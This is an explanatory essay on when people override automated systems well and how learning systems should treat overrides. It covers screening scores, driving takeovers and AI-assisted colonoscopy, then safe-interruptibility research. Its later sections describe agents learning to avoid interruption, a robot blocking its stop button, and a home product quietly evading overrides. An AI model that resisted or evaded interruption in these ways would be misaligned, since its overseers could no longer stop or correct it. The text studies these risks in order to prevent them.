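When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to order an investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault fed the program false inputs, often zeros, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

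The workers often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and for around 30% of the rest. When investigators visited families in that range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. The extra investigations therefore seem to have reached families who needed help.

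Scores that were too high caused more trouble. If the program estimated a high risk that a child would be removed from home, it flagged the report, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Workers skipped it for 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of the wrongly flagged ones. They investigated the other 57% of the wrongly flagged reports, though some of those investigations may have been justified for reasons the score did not cover.

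De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. They could hear the call, and they had the access and time to read the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed. The researchers studied past decisions, so they could not test these reasons separately. Workers who have always had the score might do worse. The program showed its score without the inputs. Displaying them might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the original records.

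### Forecasters and judges

People can add less to a system's estimates when they see only the information it has already used. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave 288 people nine facts about each of 20 school students and asked them to estimate how each student had ranked in a maths test, on a scale of 100. A statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 places on average. When people had to either accept the model's estimates unchanged or use only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its estimates by up to 10 places, 76% chose it. The group that could make adjustments had smaller errors because more of its members used the model.

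People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its estimates even slightly. In a second experiment, with 816 online participants, 47% chose the model when they could not change its estimates. The share rose to 71% when they could move each estimate by 10 or 5 places, and was still 68% when they could move it by only 2. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several older studies in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse. A tight limit therefore gave people some control while restricting how much they could worsen the forecasts.

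The same limit would be harmful if the model had a large fault. If people can change a thermostat's target by only 1 °C, they cannot make up for a sensor that reads 2 °C too low. The experiment also shows how a company could get people to accept its system more readily by adding a dial that does almost nothing. Limiting people to small adjustments is reasonable only if they can also take control away from the system entirely.

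In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. The researchers found some evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less strongly to striking events.

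### Taking over at short notice

A person who has the right information may not have time to use it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing was urgent, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 57 metres in the shortest of these times and 771 metres in the longest, so a warning that suits the average driver will come far too late for some. The automated stretches in that experiment were short. In *Long Automated Driving Phase Affects Take-Over Performance*, Bourrelly and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took over less well after longer stretches than after shorter ones.

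Skills can also fade over months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced a program to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used the program on some days and not on others. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In about three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they carried out without it.

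The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups differed and that patients were not clearly assigned to the later group at random. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how many growths they find.

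Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk suspected over-reliance on the program explained part of the fall. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. A change in how they searched seems more plausible. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such a program was running. If that is the cause, occasional days without the program are not enough to fix it, because these doctors already had them. Doctors may also need to find out which growths they missed.

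One explanation for these findings is that people override well when they have information the system lacks, enough time to use it and recent practice at doing the job unaided. The Allegheny County screeners had all three. The people who estimated test ranks had no extra information, the slowest drivers would have had too little time in an emergency, and the Polish doctors may have changed how they practised. This explanation is an inference, because no study varied all three conditions and the jobs are very different.

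The occupants of the heated house had time to act, knew how to work a thermostat and could feel that the room was too warm. They were right to lower the target temperature. But they did not know that the sensor was faulty, so they corrected the temperature each evening without fixing the sensor.

### What the user needs to see

A good control panel shows people the information they need when they override the system. The table lists four items and how the heating controller could display them.

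| Item | Example in the heated house | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | "20 °C, hall sensor, 3 minutes ago" | Trusting a decision that rests on a false or old reading |
| Present mode | "Learned schedule" or "Manual" | Waiting for a controller that is switched off |
| Scope and duration | "Living room only, until 10 p.m. tonight" | Changing every room, or every evening, by accident |
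| Expected effect | "2 °C cooler in about 90 minutes" | Turning the dial further because nothing seems to happen |

The Allegheny County case supports showing the original data as well as a summary. But a screen with hundreds of figures would be useless in an emergency, so the designer has to choose the few that could change the decision. In the house, a second thermometer's reading should be one of them.

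The panel should also show when an override ends. If a change made for one evening stays in force for months, the system keeps following an instruction that people have forgotten. But if the override responded to a dangerous fault, automatic expiry would return control to the faulty system. A comfort setting can therefore expire by itself, while a safety override should last until someone confirms that the fault has gone.

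Microsoft's design guidelines for AI products recommend making it easy to dismiss unwanted help and recover from errors, limiting disruptive changes when a system updates or adapts, and letting users decide what it monitors and how it behaves. Under Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a system that automatically changes what a user has entered should tell the user and offer a way to reverse the change. Systems commonly fail to make clear that users can make corrections, how to make them, or which output a correction applies to.

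#### When correcting takes longer than doing the work

Microsoft also warns that correcting a system repeatedly can cost users more than doing the task themselves. A simple calculation shows when this happens:

time per task with the system = time to check + error rate × time to correct

Suppose an assistant fills in expense claims. A person needs 60 seconds to complete a claim by hand, 10 seconds to check the assistant's version and 90 seconds to correct a wrong one. If 20% of the claims are wrong, the average time per claim is 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 28 seconds, and the assistant saves time as long as fewer than about 56% are wrong. But if checking a claim properly takes 45 seconds, the average at the same error rate is 63 seconds, which is slower than completing the claim by hand.

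People under pressure may check less, which makes the assistant look efficient while more errors get through. Microsoft suggests that a provider consider disabling a feature that needs frequent correction, or letting users disable it. It also advises that the system learn from corrections so that it needs fewer of them, which works only if the system learns the right thing from each one.

### Six evenings at 18 °C

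The occupants of the heated house set the target to 18 °C on six evenings only because the faulty sensor had made the room too warm. The controller recorded only the time and the new target for each change. It would have recorded the same entries if the occupants had started to prefer a cooler house, wanted to save money or been cooking.

Suppose the controller learns the evening target by averaging all 15 evenings with the faulty sensor:

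(6 × 18 + 9 × 20) / 15 = 19.2 °C

With an accurate new sensor, the house would then be 0.8 °C too cool every evening. A controller that gave more weight to recent evenings could have a larger error. Correcting the old temperature readings would not change this average.

The other nine evenings are misleading too, because the occupants left the target at 20 °C while the room was at 22 °C. They may have been out, busy or unwilling to get up, but a controller that treats the lack of an override as approval would count those evenings as successes. People who frequently override also supply more of the training data than people who put up with the same fault, so a manufacturer that pools data from many homes will learn mostly from the first group.

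### Learning that ignores interruptions

Researchers have asked how a system can keep learning its task without learning from being interrupted. The question arises in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. Interruptions usually reduce the reward, so the program may learn to avoid whatever tends to come before them.

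*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes and the person only wanted to keep it dry.

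They call a learning program safely interruptible if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether a program has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Many programs store a value Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the program moves this value towards a new estimate. Two common methods differ in one term:

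Q-learning: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in the next situation]

Sarsa: new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q of the next action actually taken]

Here r is the immediate reward, α sets how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot's estimated value is 8 for "go outside" and 6 for "stay inside". It goes outside and receives no immediate reward. Outside, its estimated value is 10 for "carry a box" and 2 for "stop", and a person forces it to stop.

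Q-learning: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 8.5

Sarsa: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.9

The Q-learning robot still assigns a higher value to going outside, because its update uses the best action available there, whatever the person made it do. The Sarsa robot's update uses the forced stop, so it now assigns a higher value to staying in. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change repairs Sarsa. During an interruption, the update uses an action the program would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. If that action is "carry a box", the result is again 8.5.

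#### Limits of the guarantee

The way the system records an interruption matters as much as the update rule. In the example, the log records that the robot stopped. If it instead recorded that the robot chose to carry a box and ended up indoors with no reward, Q-learning would lower the value of carrying boxes. With a best indoor value of 8, it would fall from 10 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 8) = 8.6. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the program's own behaviour rather than a feature of its surroundings.

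The proof also requires the program to keep trying every action in every situation. If a person always stopped the robot at the same door, the robot could never learn what lies beyond it. The stop command must therefore sometimes fail, with a probability that shrinks over time. One schedule in the paper sets the chance that a command works at step t to 1 − c/log(t), where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the command would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows learning in those situations. That failure rate is too high for an emergency stop, so a developer would have to let the robot explore dangerous situations in a simulator.

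Switching learning off during each interruption does not always prevent a robot from learning to resist interruption. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that happens to block the way to its stop button during training. That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot may come to prefer blocking the button even if it never learns anything while stopped. In the paper's small simulated world, a trained program earned 9,967 points per trial without interruptions and 5,655 with them. A program that kept learning could gain roughly the difference by disabling the button.

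Riedl and Harrison propose moving the program into a simulation whenever someone presses the override button, so that it keeps receiving rewards while a person controls the real machine. The simulation would have to match reality closely, because the program might learn to seek interruptions if the task were easier there, or to avoid them if it were harder.

### One car's interruption teaches another

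When several systems learn together, one can learn from interruptions to another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but he does not dare to when Bob's car is very close behind. Both cars earn more reward when they travel fast, so Bob's car learns to follow dangerously closely, although Bob has never interrupted it. Adam then cannot slow down safely when he needs to for snow.

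This can happen even if each car uses a method that is safe for a single learner. For example, suppose two programs each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. If the second program chooses 0 on 90% of turns, the first earns 0.9 points per turn on average by choosing 0. Now a person interrupts the second program on half of its turns and forces it to choose 1. It then chooses 0 on only 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of turns, so the first program earns more by choosing 1 and learns to do that, even though nobody has interrupted it.

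El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the problem disappears if every program can observe what all the others did. That quickly becomes impractical as the number of programs grows. They propose instead to signal to each program whether any program was interrupted during a step, so that they can all leave the interrupted steps out of their learning. In the game, the second program would again have chosen 0 on 90% of the remaining turns.

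Leaving interrupted steps out of the training records can mislead a system. Suppose a robot crosses an icy yard 100 times and skids on 20 of those crossings, and a person takes over at every skid. If the developer deletes the interrupted crossings, the records contain 80 crossings and no skids, so the robot learns that ice is harmless. Orseau and Armstrong warn of this kind of bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid it in their proof by assuming that an interruption does not depend on how the step turns out. That assumption fails when people intervene because something has just gone wrong.

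A similar effect could occur in a block of flats. If one household turns its heating off for two weeks, less heat comes through the wall, and the controller next door may learn that its own flat needs more heating. A signal between the controllers would prevent this error, but it would also let the neighbours know that the first household may be away.

### Learning from interventions on purpose

Some developers do want a system to learn from being overridden. When a trainer takes over from a robot that is doing a task badly, the correction shows what the robot needs to learn. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on tasks such as assembling computer parts and furniture. A person watched and took over when an arm went wrong, and the program learned from both its own attempts and the corrections.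 After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the arms succeeded almost every time. Their average success rate was about twice that of methods that only imitated people.

*RLIF* (2023) describes a related method that penalizes the robot whenever a person intervenes, so the robot learns to behave in ways that lead to fewer interventions. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent this tendency. In a laboratory the tendency can be harmless, because the robot cannot reach the trainer's controls and can avoid a takeover only by doing the task better. A product in someone's home may have other ways to reduce overrides, such as changing the temperature too slowly for anyone to notice.

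The two approaches make different assumptions about who is right. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the task correctly and that interruptions, like the rain at the warehouse, are unrelated to it. Luo and colleagues assume that the trainer steps in because the robot is performing poorly. People could override a product in daily use for either reason. A system that ignores all overrides will repeat its mistakes, but one that learns from all of them will also learn from accidents, passing moods and faulty sensors. A trainer's good advice can also go out of date. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, a user's stored corrections kept steering the robot after that user had left.

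### Waiting until the reason is known

The system should obey every permitted override at once but keep it out of training until somebody knows the reason. It stores the override with the time, the data it was using and the mode it was in. People can give the reason by answering a short question.

| Reason | What the controller does now | What it does with the record |
|---|---|---|
| "I want this from now on" | Changes the schedule | Uses it for training |
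| "Just for tonight" | Changes the target until bedtime | Keeps it out of training |
| "Something is wrong" | Changes the target and asks for a sensor check | Holds back the override and the readings around it |
| No answer | Changes the target until bedtime | Holds it back and asks again if the pattern repeats |

The question should come after the override has taken effect, and it should be rare and easy to skip. If it appears every time someone turns the dial, people will press whichever answer makes it go away, and the system will collect false reasons, which are worse than none.

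People can also give an honest answer without knowing the cause. On the first warm evening, the occupants would probably have said "too warm", which was true but would not have identified the sensor as a possible cause. The controller should therefore keep monitoring the overrides that it does not learn from. Suppose the household had previously turned the heating down on about one evening in 15. If evenings were independent, they would turn it down on six or more evenings by chance in only about one in 4,000 15-evening periods. The cause could be a bad sensor or a new preference, but the pattern is unusual enough to justify asking the occupants to compare the reading with another thermometer.

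A controller that held records back until someone explained them would be slow to learn real changes, such as the occupants' new working hours from day 15, and would keep heating at the wrong times. Asking the occupants after the second or third similar change would limit the delay. An answer such as "I'm ill at home" is also sensitive, so the controller should store only the category, preferably on the device.

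Records held back from training must also remain available for safety tests. If the robot in the icy yard trains only on its 80 uninterrupted crossings, its developer still has to count the 20 skids when judging whether it can cross alone. In the heated house, once the occupants have found the bad sensor, the controller can mark the six evenings as caused by a fault, so the evening target stays at 20 °C.
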